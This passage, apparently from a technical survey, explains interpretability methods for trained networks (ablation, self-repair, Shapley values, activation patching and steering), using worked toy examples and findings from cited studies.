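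This intervention is sustained, but it need not be permanent. *Mathematical modeling of the Candida albicans yeast to hyphal transition*, a study of a fungus that switches between two forms, notes that control of the feedback vertex set can end once the system reaches the target attractor. However, source units, which receive no input from the rest of the network, must stay at the required values. In a trained network, the closest equivalent to a source unit is an external input such as a fixed instruction.

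A wiring diagram with missing connections can give the wrong set of components. *Using linkage logic theory to control dynamics of a gene regulatory network* (Kobayashi, Maeda and colleagues, 2021) reports that manipulating a feedback vertex set in sea squirt embryos reproduced six of seven cell types. It did not produce the seventh, muscle, because the diagram lacked the necessary information. Researchers know every connection inside a trained network, but they can make a similar mistake by leaving out the path outside it that carries each output back to the next input. That path creates loops that do not appear in a diagram of the network alone.

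### Discrete time

Trained networks usually update in steps. Luna and Ugalde (2007), in *Dominant Vertices in Regulatory Networks Dynamics*, had already proved a related result for a class of systems that do so:

xᵥ(t + 1) = a·xᵥ(t) + (1 − a)·Dᵥ(inputs to v), with 0 ≤ a < 1.

Each Dᵥ is constant except where an input crosses a threshold. To check whether a set U is dominant, we repeatedly add every unit whose inputs all lie in the set so far. U is dominant if the set eventually covers the network. In a network without source units, the dominant sets are exactly the feedback vertex sets.

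Luna and Ugalde proved that if two runs come to agree on a dominant set, they come to agree across the whole network, provided both stay at least a fixed distance from every threshold. Without that condition, two runs could be arbitrarily close and still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Agreement spreads in stages, so it takes longer when more rounds are needed to cover the network.

They also constructed networks of any size in which every unit can reach every other and yet a single unit is dominant. In one such layout, unit 1 influences all the others, and every other unit influences only those with lower numbers. With 100 units, this layout has 5,049 of the 9,900 possible connections between different units, but removing unit 1 leaves no loops, so the arrangement of the connections matters more than their number.

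### Densely connected networks

The recurrent layer of a trained network normally connects every unit to every other in both directions, so any two units form a loop. A feedback vertex set must include at least one unit from every loop, so it contains at least n − 1 of the n units, or all n if every unit has a self-loop. Knowing that controlling nearly every unit is sufficient doesn't help identify which units matter.

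The problem begins well before a network is fully connected. In one of the organisational networks that Zañudo and colleagues analysed, which had 38% of the possible connections, the smallest set they found contained 66 of the 77 members. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, it contained about 80 of the 297 neurons. A researcher could ignore weak connections in a trained network to get a sparser diagram, but the theorem would then no longer guarantee anything about the original network.

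A feed-forward network has the opposite problem because a single pass contains no loops. The smallest feedback vertex set is therefore empty, and the result reduces to the fact that the input determines the output.

However, the theorem requires a set that works for every allowed choice of functions, and a trained network has only one, so a smaller set may be enough. Zañudo and colleagues report that five of the seven units are enough in the mouse clock model. In a model of fruit fly development, the set based on wiring has 52 units, including source units, but controlling 16 is enough. Newby, Zañudo and Albert (2023), in *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks*, tested smaller sets in nine random networks of on/off units, each with 100 different sets of rules. The feedback vertex sets had five to nine units, and they used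 the wiring to rank smaller subsets. Almost all the top-ranked subsets of three units gave strong control under at least 90% of the rule sets. These networks were sparse, with about two inputs per unit, and had rules typical of biology, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking to work in a dense trained network.

An artificial example shows how large the gap can be. Take 100 units that all respond to their average m:

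dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + tanh(2m).

Every unit influences every other and satisfies the decay condition, so the smallest feedback vertex set has 99 units. But the average m follows dm/dt = −m + tanh(2m) regardless of the individual values, and differences between units die away. Every unit ends near 0.96 if m starts above zero and near −0.96 if it starts below. Starting from the upper state, holding any 17 units at −0.96 brings the other 83 down to the lower state. If only 16 are held, the rest settle at about 0.7.

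### Fixed points and decisive directions

In this example, the outcome depends on one direction in activation space, along which all units change equally. When the network is in the upper state, subtracting 1 from every unit moves the average just below zero, and the network goes to the lower state. Adding 5 to half the units and subtracting 5 from the others changes each unit five times as much, but it leaves the average unchanged and has no lasting effect.

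David Sussillo and Omri Barak presented a general way to find such directions in trained recurrent networks in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). Write the network as dh/dt = F(h), with its external input held constant, and search for states that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h)‖².

A state with q = 0 is a fixed point, and one with a very small q is a slow point, where the network's state changes slowly. Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ follows dδ/dt ≈ Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Under this equation, a displacement along an eigenvector of J stays along that eigenvector. It shrinks if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative, grows if it is positive, and persists if it is close to zero.

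The averaging network has three fixed points, with all units at 0, 0.96 or −0.96. At zero, the direction that changes all units equally has eigenvalue 1, and the other 99 directions have eigenvalue −1. Zero is therefore a saddle point, which repels the state along the first direction and attracts it along the other 99. At the other two fixed points, every eigenvalue is negative.

Sussillo and Barak found a similar arrangement in a network trained to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally delivered a positive or negative pulse, and the matching output had to hold the sign of its latest pulse. The trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, with saddle points between them. An input pulse changed the memory by pushing the state from one basin of attraction into another. The few directions along which the saddle points repel the state are therefore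 good candidates for intervention, though each is spread over many units.

Later work found networks with a line of nearly fixed points instead of separate ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found such a line in recurrent networks trained to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Each word moved the state along the line, so the state's position kept a running total of the evidence. Mante and colleagues (2013) had found similar lines in a network trained to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on context. They also showed that the direction in which a network stores a value can differ from the direction in which an input must push the state to change that value.

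Two units are enough to see the difference:

dh₁/dt = 5h₂,  dh₂/dt = −h₂.

In the long run h₂ is always zero and only h₁ holds a value, so a probe on the final state would find only h₁. But a push of 1 on h₁ changes the stored value by 1, while the same push on h₂ changes it by 5 before h₂ decays. The eigenvectors of the transposed matrix Jᵀ show how strongly each unit feeds into the stored value, here in the ratio 1 to 5, so a researcher choosing where to intervene should compute them as well.

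This analysis requires a fixed-size state and a constant or nearly constant input. A transformer's key-value cache grows with every token, so the method does not apply directly to transformers. Even in a recurrent agent, the observation changes after each move, and a direction that persists under one observation may fade under the next.

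## Removing a component: ablation

Unlike fixed-point analysis, ablation works on any network that a researcher can run and modify. To ablate a component is to remove its contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. The steps are:

1. Choose a component A, a set of starting situations D and an outcome Y.
2. Run the network from each situation without intervening, and record Y.
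3. Run it again from the same situations, but replace A's activation with a value a that does not depend on the current input. Let everything downstream recompute.
4. For a long-run effect, repeat the replacement at every step, and let the network produce its own actions or tokens until the rollout ends.
5. Compare the two distributions of Y.

Step 4 calls for a sustained intervention because many networks recompute a component's activation at every step. In a language model, the researcher should also ablate the component at the prompt tokens. Otherwise the key-value cache will still hold keys and values that depend on the component's normal activation.

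### Choosing the replacement value

Removing a component always means replacing its activation with another value, because downstream units still take it as input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual choices of replacement value. Let A(x) be the component's normal activation on input x, M(x) the network's normal output, and M(x, a) its output when a replaces A(x).

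| Ablation | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean | a = E[A(X′)] | What happens if it always outputs its average? |
| Resampling | a = A(X′) | What happens if it carries information about an unrelated input? |
| Optimal | a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | How well could the network do without any information from it? |

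Here X and X′ are independent random draws from D, and L measures how far apart two outputs are. Counterfactual ablation instead takes the component's value from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. This preserves whatever the two inputs have in common, so it removes only part of the component's information.

Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then treat the input as a different one or enter a state that never occurred in training.

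All four methods in the table delete the same information, because none of the replacement values depends on the current input. Optimal ablation increases the loss least because it uses the best constant. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do better. Resampling uses a different constant each time, so its average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any increase in loss beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

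The extra harm from the replacement value can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. So almost nine tenths of the apparent effect of zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value.

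### When zero is a goal

The corridor agent's goal unit g stores a position, so setting g to zero makes position 0 the goal rather than removing the goal. If the agent starts at 0, it stands still, and a researcher could easily conclude that it no longer has a goal. But an agent that starts at 3 walks back to 0 and stops there, which shows that it still has one.

The other methods have their own problems. Suppose the agent always starts at 0, and the goal is 5 in 60% of the test runs and −5 in the other 40%.

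| Ablation of g | Value written to g | Runs that end on a different square |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 1 | 100% |
| Resampling | 5 or −5 | 48% |
| Optimal | 5 | 40% |

The mean is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, a square where the agent never stops in a normal run. Resampling changes the destination only when the new goal differs from the old one, which has probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The optimal constant is the more common goal if the loss is the share of runs that end on a different square, but it is the mean if the loss is the squared distance between the two end points. The loss should match the outcome under study. For a long-run outcome, finding the best constant requires regenerating whole rollouts, which takes a lot of compute if the component is a vector of several hundred numbers.

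Suppose the goal is 5 in every test run. Mean, resampling and optimal ablation would all set g to 5 and change nothing, even though g determines where the agent goes. A null result is therefore informative only if the information the component might carry varies across the test runs.

### Necessary parts that decide nothing

Ablation removes a component, leaving the rest of the network intact, to test whether a behaviour survives in a given set of situations. If the behaviour disappears, the component is necessary for it under those conditions, but this doesn't establish what the component determines.

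If a researcher holds the corridor agent's motor unit m at 0, the agent never leaves its starting square, even though only g specifies the destination. Holding g at 0 instead sends the agent to square 0. The two ablations therefore produce identical rollouts when the agent starts at square 0, but different end points when it starts at square 3. To learn that g specifies the destination, the researcher still has to write several different values into g and see where the agent goes.

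Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how this confusion can arise in a real machine. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, and recorded whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

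| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Removing any one of 186 transistors stopped only a single game. Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and none is specialised for a game. Which game runs depends on the program in memory, which the lesions left unchanged. The 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game resemble the motor unit m, since the processor needs them whatever it is running.

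The choice of outcome also limits the result. A transistor that the game needs only when the player jumps would count as having no impact, because the first frame appears before anyone has played. Forcing a transistor on, like zeroing g, replaces its value with a fixed one, and some of the damage may come from that fixed value. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could control exactly which code the processor was running. The equivalent for a network is to ablate the same component across many tasks. If performance drops on every task, the component is probably general machinery. If it drops on only one, the component is a better candidate for further tests, though this pattern can also mislead, as the 186 transistors show.

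### Redundant copies

Ablation can also miss components that select the behaviour. Suppose the corridor agent has two goal units, g₁ and g₂, both holding 5, and m = sign(max(g₁, g₂) − x). Zeroing either unit alone leaves the maximum at 5, so the agent still goes to 5. Zeroing both lowers the maximum to 0, so the agent goes to 0. Removing one unit at a time would therefore show no effect, even though overwriting either unit with 8 would send the agent to 8.

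Exact copies are probably rare in trained networks, but components that can compensate for one another are common. Kevin Wang and colleagues found an early example in 2022, in GPT-2-small's handling of sentences about two people. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this case. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the correct name to the output. The model's score for the correct name is normally 2.57 higher than its score for the other name, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

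### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They resampled one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is the change in that score when later layers respond to the ablation. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation should also disrupt later layers. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

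Some of this compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the most likely token but lowered it less after the ablation. The compensation must have a cause other than dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produces backup heads.

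Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single attention heads and ordinary text, across several families of models. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

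They also found that part of self-repair arises because a transformer divides its final activations by their overall size before computing scores. Removing a head tends to shrink the activations, so the division makes every other contribution larger. This accounted for up to about 30% of self-repair on average. Another part came from neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. Suppose one component adds x to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has replaced the first.

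The amount of self-repair can change during fine-tuning, so a measurement made beforehand may not hold afterwards. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair after removing one name-copying head increased as researchers fine-tuned the model on the same task. This result is preliminary and covers only that head.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, even when nothing had been removed. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes added to the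 same direction instead, mostly in the earlier part of the network. This mechanism can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, does not show this pattern between neighbouring layers.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair is constant opposition that ablation releases. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for true-or-false verdicts on pairs of statements, one true and one false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict.

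They then set these neurons to a range of values. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing a with v gives a "dose" of

λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a).

The dose λ is 1 if v = a, which changes nothing, −1 if v = a′, which makes the neuron signal the opposite verdict, and 0 halfway between, where the signal is neutral. Zero ablation can produce very different doses on different pairs. On a pair with activations 5 and −5, setting the neuron to 0 gives λ = 0 and removes the signal. On a pair with activations 5 and 3, it gives λ = −4, which pushes the neuron far past the value for the opposite verdict. Mean ablation and resampling have a similar problem, since their doses also depend on the data and vary between pairs.

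For 68 of the 81 downstream directions that the neurons could influence, the contribution to the correct verdict fitted a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ.

Fifty-two of the directions had a negative slope γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, because the stronger the main neurons' signal, the less they support the correct verdict, and in many cases they oppose it. Their contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. If the counterweights had switched on only when the main signal was lost, their contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped.

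A counterweight can look like an idle backup. If its contribution is b + γλ, with b = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes 0 in the intact network (λ = 1) and 2 when the signal is removed (λ = 0). In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the intervention could reach fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. The linear law may not explain the other three.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%. The difference may be due to the intervention, since giving a neuron its value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shrink the activations the way removing a whole head does. The linear relationship also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond that range. Someone planning an ablation would benefit most from working out how far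 the replacement moves the component relative to its normal range, and from trying several values.

None of these studies followed the effects of an ablation through a longer generated answer, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to one. Over a whole rollout, an agent can also recover in later steps, as the corridor agent does after one wrong move.

### Removing components together

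The simplest remedy for redundancy is to remove several components at once. Let δ(S) be the damage from removing a set S. The interaction between two components u and v is

δ({u, v}) − δ({u}) − δ({v}).

The damage is 1 if the corridor agent no longer reaches 5 and 0 if it still does. Removing both goal units causes damage but removing either one alone does not, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive interaction suggests that the components can replace each other. In the original agent, removing either g or m is enough to stop the agent from reaching 5, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative interaction suggests that the components belong to the same chain.

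Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested joint removal on an artificial network whose redundant pairs were known in advance. Removing units one at a time identified the critical ones, but finding the redundant pairs required removing two units together. Tomaszewski also used the results to predict the effects of untried removals, and the average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of pairs tested rose from 4 to 56. But the method did not reliably find pairs of units with complementary roles.

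Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Even sets of three may be too small, since removing the three main name-copying heads barely affected the output.

If the researcher already knows the main components, there is a cheaper option. Gong and colleagues remove the known set first, and then measure how much the effect of each remaining component grows:

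growth(u) = (size of u's effect with the main set removed) − (size of u's effect with it intact).

This takes two runs for each candidate and two that all candidates share, or 284 runs per input for the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2-small. In the resulting ranking, a random one of the eight known backup heads came above a random other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method was therefore detecting backups for the particular heads removed, not just a general response to damage.

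Gong and colleagues also proved that scores computed on the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. If the backup is entirely inactive, the two can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so gradient screening would miss the backup too.

### Shapley values

Shapley values can divide responsibility among components even when we don't know the main ones in advance. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. As Sharkey and colleagues note, interpretability researchers have used them to describe how a model's decisions depend on its inputs, but the same calculation works for internal components.

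Imagine removing all n components one at a time in some order. Let v(K) be the outcome when only the components in the set K are intact. A component's Shapley value is the average drop in the outcome when its turn comes, over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(K) − v(K without i)],

where the sum runs over the orders, and K is the set still intact just before the removal of i.

Take the corridor agent with two goal units, and let v be 1 if it reaches square 5 and 0 if it doesn't. The three components can be removed in six orders:

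- If m goes first (two orders), the agent fails at once, so m gets the credit.
- If one goal unit goes first and m second (two orders), the agent fails when m goes, so m gets the credit again.
- If both goal units go before m (two orders), the agent fails when the second goal unit goes. Each goal unit gets the credit in one of these orders.

The Shapley value of m is therefore 4/6 = 2/3, and each goal unit gets 1/6. The three values add up to 1, the difference between the intact agent and one with all three components removed. The Shapley values show that the goal units matter, whereas removing one component at a time would have given m a score of 1 and each goal unit a score of 0.

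Shapley values don't show which component selects the destination. In the original agent, g and m each get 1/2. Adding a second goal unit raises m's value to 2/3 and lowers the combined value of the goal units to 1/3, even though the goal units still specify the destination and m still only carries it out. A high Shapley value indicates that success often depends on a component, which is still a claim about necessity.

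The values also depend on what replaces the missing components, because most of the calculation involves networks with many components removed. In one test on the name task, Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections between components in GPT-2-small and ablated the rest. With optimal constants, the loss was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

Exact Shapley values require the outcome for every possible set of components. Twenty components have about a million such sets, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can instead estimate the values by averaging each component's effect over a random sample of removal orders. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and removing a component never improves it, 100 orders give a standard error of at most 0.05. For 144 heads, this still takes about 14,400 complete rollouts from each starting point, and more if the network samples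 its actions at random. It is therefore usually better to group components first, or to calculate Shapley values only for a shortlist.

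## Replacing a component's state: patching and steering

To learn what a component determines, a researcher has to give it other meaningful values, such as 8 for the corridor agent's goal unit. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which numbers would mean "go to square 8", so researchers usually take the values from another run in which the network behaves differently, a method called activation patching.

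### Patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" (the source) and "The Colosseum is in" (the destination).
2. Run the network on the source and save the activation of the component under test.
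3. Run the network on the destination, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one.
4. Let everything downstream recompute, and record a metric M, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".
5. Compare M with its values in the two unpatched runs.

The choice of inputs limits what the experiment can find. The Louvre and Colosseum sentences share a language and a form, so patching between them can't pick out components that handle only language or form. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would test for components that handle language.

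A normalised effect makes results comparable across inputs:

E = (M_patched − M_destination) / (M_source − M_destination).

If M is 4 in the source run, −2 in the destination run and 2.5 after the patch, then E = 4.5/6 = 0.75. E is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it reproduced the source's result. But a patch that only damaged the model, leaving both cities equally likely, would give M = 0 and so E = 2/6 = 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual scores as well as their difference. They advise against using probabilities for exploration, because adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

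### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Often the network performs the behaviour of interest in one run but not in the other. Copying a state from the working run into the failing run, called denoising, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a state from the failing run into the working run, called noising, tests whether the working state it replaces is necessary.

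The two can disagree, as a pair of agents shows. One is the corridor agent with two goal units, which heads for the larger of their values. The other has one goal unit g and an on/off switch s, where m = s · sign(g − x). Both agents start at 0. In the working run every goal unit holds 5 and the switch is 1, and in the failing run the goal units and the switch are all 0.

| Component patched | Working value into failing run | Failing value into working run |
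|---|---|---|
| g₁ in the agent with two goal units | Agent reaches 5 | Agent still reaches 5 |
| g in the agent with a switch | Agent stays at 0 | Agent stays at 0 |

So g₁ is sufficient but not necessary, while g in the agent with a switch is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these arrangements to OR and AND gates, and treat backup heads as a case of OR.

"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the patched component still relies on everything left intact in the failing run. A late component's value from the working run also contains the results of earlier computation. In a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring one late neuron is enough, because its value already reflects both words. Components near the output therefore tend to score well on tests of sufficiency for the next token, even if they don't affect anything after it.

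### Isolating one route

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. Suppose patching A changes the output, and B reads from A. The effect may pass through B, or A may act on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing A's contribution to the input of only one chosen receiver.

The technique comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of GPT-2-small that found the backup heads. The researchers ran the model on the original input with the sending head patched and all other heads frozen at their original values, and saved the value the receiver would have taken. They then ran the model on the original input again, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one.

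A two-layer network shows what this measures. Let a = f₀(x) + x and y = f₁(a) + a, with f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = 3a. At x = 1, a is 3 and y is 12. Replacing the output of f₀ with its value at x = 0 lowers a to 1 and y to 4, a drop of 8. If only f₁ receives the lower value of a, y is 3 + 3 = 6, a drop of 6. The remaining drop of 2 comes from the direct route from f₀ to y, which bypasses f₁. The two parts add up exactly because the functions are linear, which is rarely true in a trained network.

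*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of routes. The researchers studied induction heads, which make a model repeat earlier text. If "Nathan" has already appeared, for example, the model is likely to continue "N" with "athan". In the simplest account of how they work in a two-layer model, one earlier head passes the induction heads information about which token came before each position. The routes in that account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss, and adding more routes raised this to 48.6%. The researchers had identified plausible heads, but much of the information reached the induction heads by routes that the simple account left out.

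### From one token to complete rollouts

For a long-run effect, replace M with the average outcome Y over regenerated rollouts:

E = (mean Y_patched − mean Y_destination) / (mean Y_source − mean Y_destination).

If an agent reaches the left-hand goal in 90% of source rollouts, 10% of destination rollouts and 50% of patched ones, the effect is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. With 100 independent rollouts in each condition, the effect's standard error is about 0.07.

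In the corridor, let the source run have its goal at −5 and the destination run at 5, with both starting at 0. The normalised effect on position then depends on when it is measured:

| Patch | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, at the first step only | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| g, at the first step only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m, with the source's recorded value at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

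The last row is misleading because patching in the recorded values of m, which are −1 five times and then 0, only replays the source agent's moves. If the destination agent starts at square 2 instead, the replay takes it to −3, whereas patching g still takes it to −5. A sustained patch from a recorded rollout can likewise copy in decisions that the source network had already made. Patching once, early on, and then leaving the network alone is safer. If the network refreshes the component at every step, the researcher can hold it at its value from the start of the source run.

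Matching the two runs also becomes harder as they diverge. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, handles texts of different lengths by copying only the token positions that both texts have. The fortieth token may still play a different role in each text, which is another reason to patch before the rollouts separate.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) followed an edit through several generated steps. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each move. The moves followed the rules of one of two mathematical groups, Q₈ or D₈, and one bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, the researchers changed the bit's internal value but not the written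 token. They did this by adding the difference between the average activations for the two states, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace.

In the main model, the next state matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. For edits in random subspaces, the figure was about 2%. Changing the upcoming move changed the next state accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer. When the model generated the text itself, each of the next three states was consistent with the edit in about 86% of D₈ cases, and less often for Q₈. From the second state onwards, though, the model could read the altered value in its own text, so these figures do not show that the internal edit lasted.

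### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations at a strength α that the experimenter sets:

h′ = h + αv.

A patch copies a value that the network computed on a real input, whereas steering can move h′ far from anything the network normally produces.

In the corridor, adding 3 to g once moves the end point three squares to the right. Because g keeps its value from one step to the next, adding 3 at every step would move the goal away faster than the agent can walk.

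Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured how increasing the steering strength affects a model's preference for the desired attitude and its utility, meaning its ability to give a valid answer at all. They used the probabilities of two matched answers, one showing the desired attitude and one showing its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and utility is calculated from their sum. For example, if both probabilities start at 0.03 and steering changes them to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises from 0 to 2.2 while the sum falls from 0.06 to 0.01.

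As Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength, preference rose steadily at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined on either side. They attribute the decline to activations leaving their usual region, an assumption their curve fits support but don't prove. A researcher measuring long-run effects has to watch for this decline, because incoherent text can look like a change in behaviour. For example, if the outcome is the share of conversations that end in a refusal, a model that produces gibberish will appear to have stopped refusing.

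### When steering works and patching does not

Shih and colleagues also tested whether successful steering recreates a state the model would reach naturally. They used function vectors, which combine the average outputs of a few attention heads that help a model carry out a task shown by examples. Each prompt contained ten examples and a query. The researchers left the examples correct in the source prompts but shuffled the answers among the examples in the destination prompts. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish.

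The researchers intervened only at the final token of the prompt. Their reference patch copied the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, which made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. For each intervention, they measured the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, then divided the average gain by the reference patch's average gain.

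| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Activation copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector for a different task, usual strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

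Replacing the activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from patching all remaining layers. The steering vectors worked at 77 times the length of the median natural change between the two prompts in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, but had almost no effect at natural size.

The comparison with the reference patch needs care because that patch includes the last layer, where the final token's activation directly determines the next token's probabilities, so it was almost bound to succeed. The single-layer patch was at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, where the relevant information may still have been at other tokens. Shih and colleagues say they tested only this site and the task state could be elsewhere or spread out. They also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

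Even so, these results weaken any claim that a direction governs behaviour just because adding it changes the output. In Qwen, the vector for the wrong task worked at least as well as the vector for the right one. Llama responded much more selectively, but still only when the vector was scaled to an unnatural size. In both models, subtracting the vector again at a later layer removed the task-specific effect, unless the subtraction came late in the network. The experiments showed no sign that either model had quickly turned the vector into a task state of its own.

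The register edit in the state-tracking models is stronger evidence because later computation used the new value according to its meaning. A comparable test for a direction that supposedly holds a goal would change the goal by a natural amount, start the agent from several places, and check whether it reaches the new goal from each. Equally large changes in other directions should not have the same effect.

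### States the network never reaches

A vector 77 times the natural size, like some ablations, can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself, so the network's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Patching has this problem too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that averaged differences, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and patches along learned directions also depart from natural activations in practice.

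A departure from natural activations can be harmless, since later weights may cancel it out. Harmful departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), and its output is zero for all natural inputs of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's output is now 0.5, which alone changes the decision from B to A, so the intervention gives the expected answer through a unit that plays no part in natural A decisions.

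An edit can also seem harmless in one context and change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues consider this impossible to rule out in practice, because that would require testing every context. A long rollout passes through many contexts, so an edit that changes nothing at first could still change behaviour much later.

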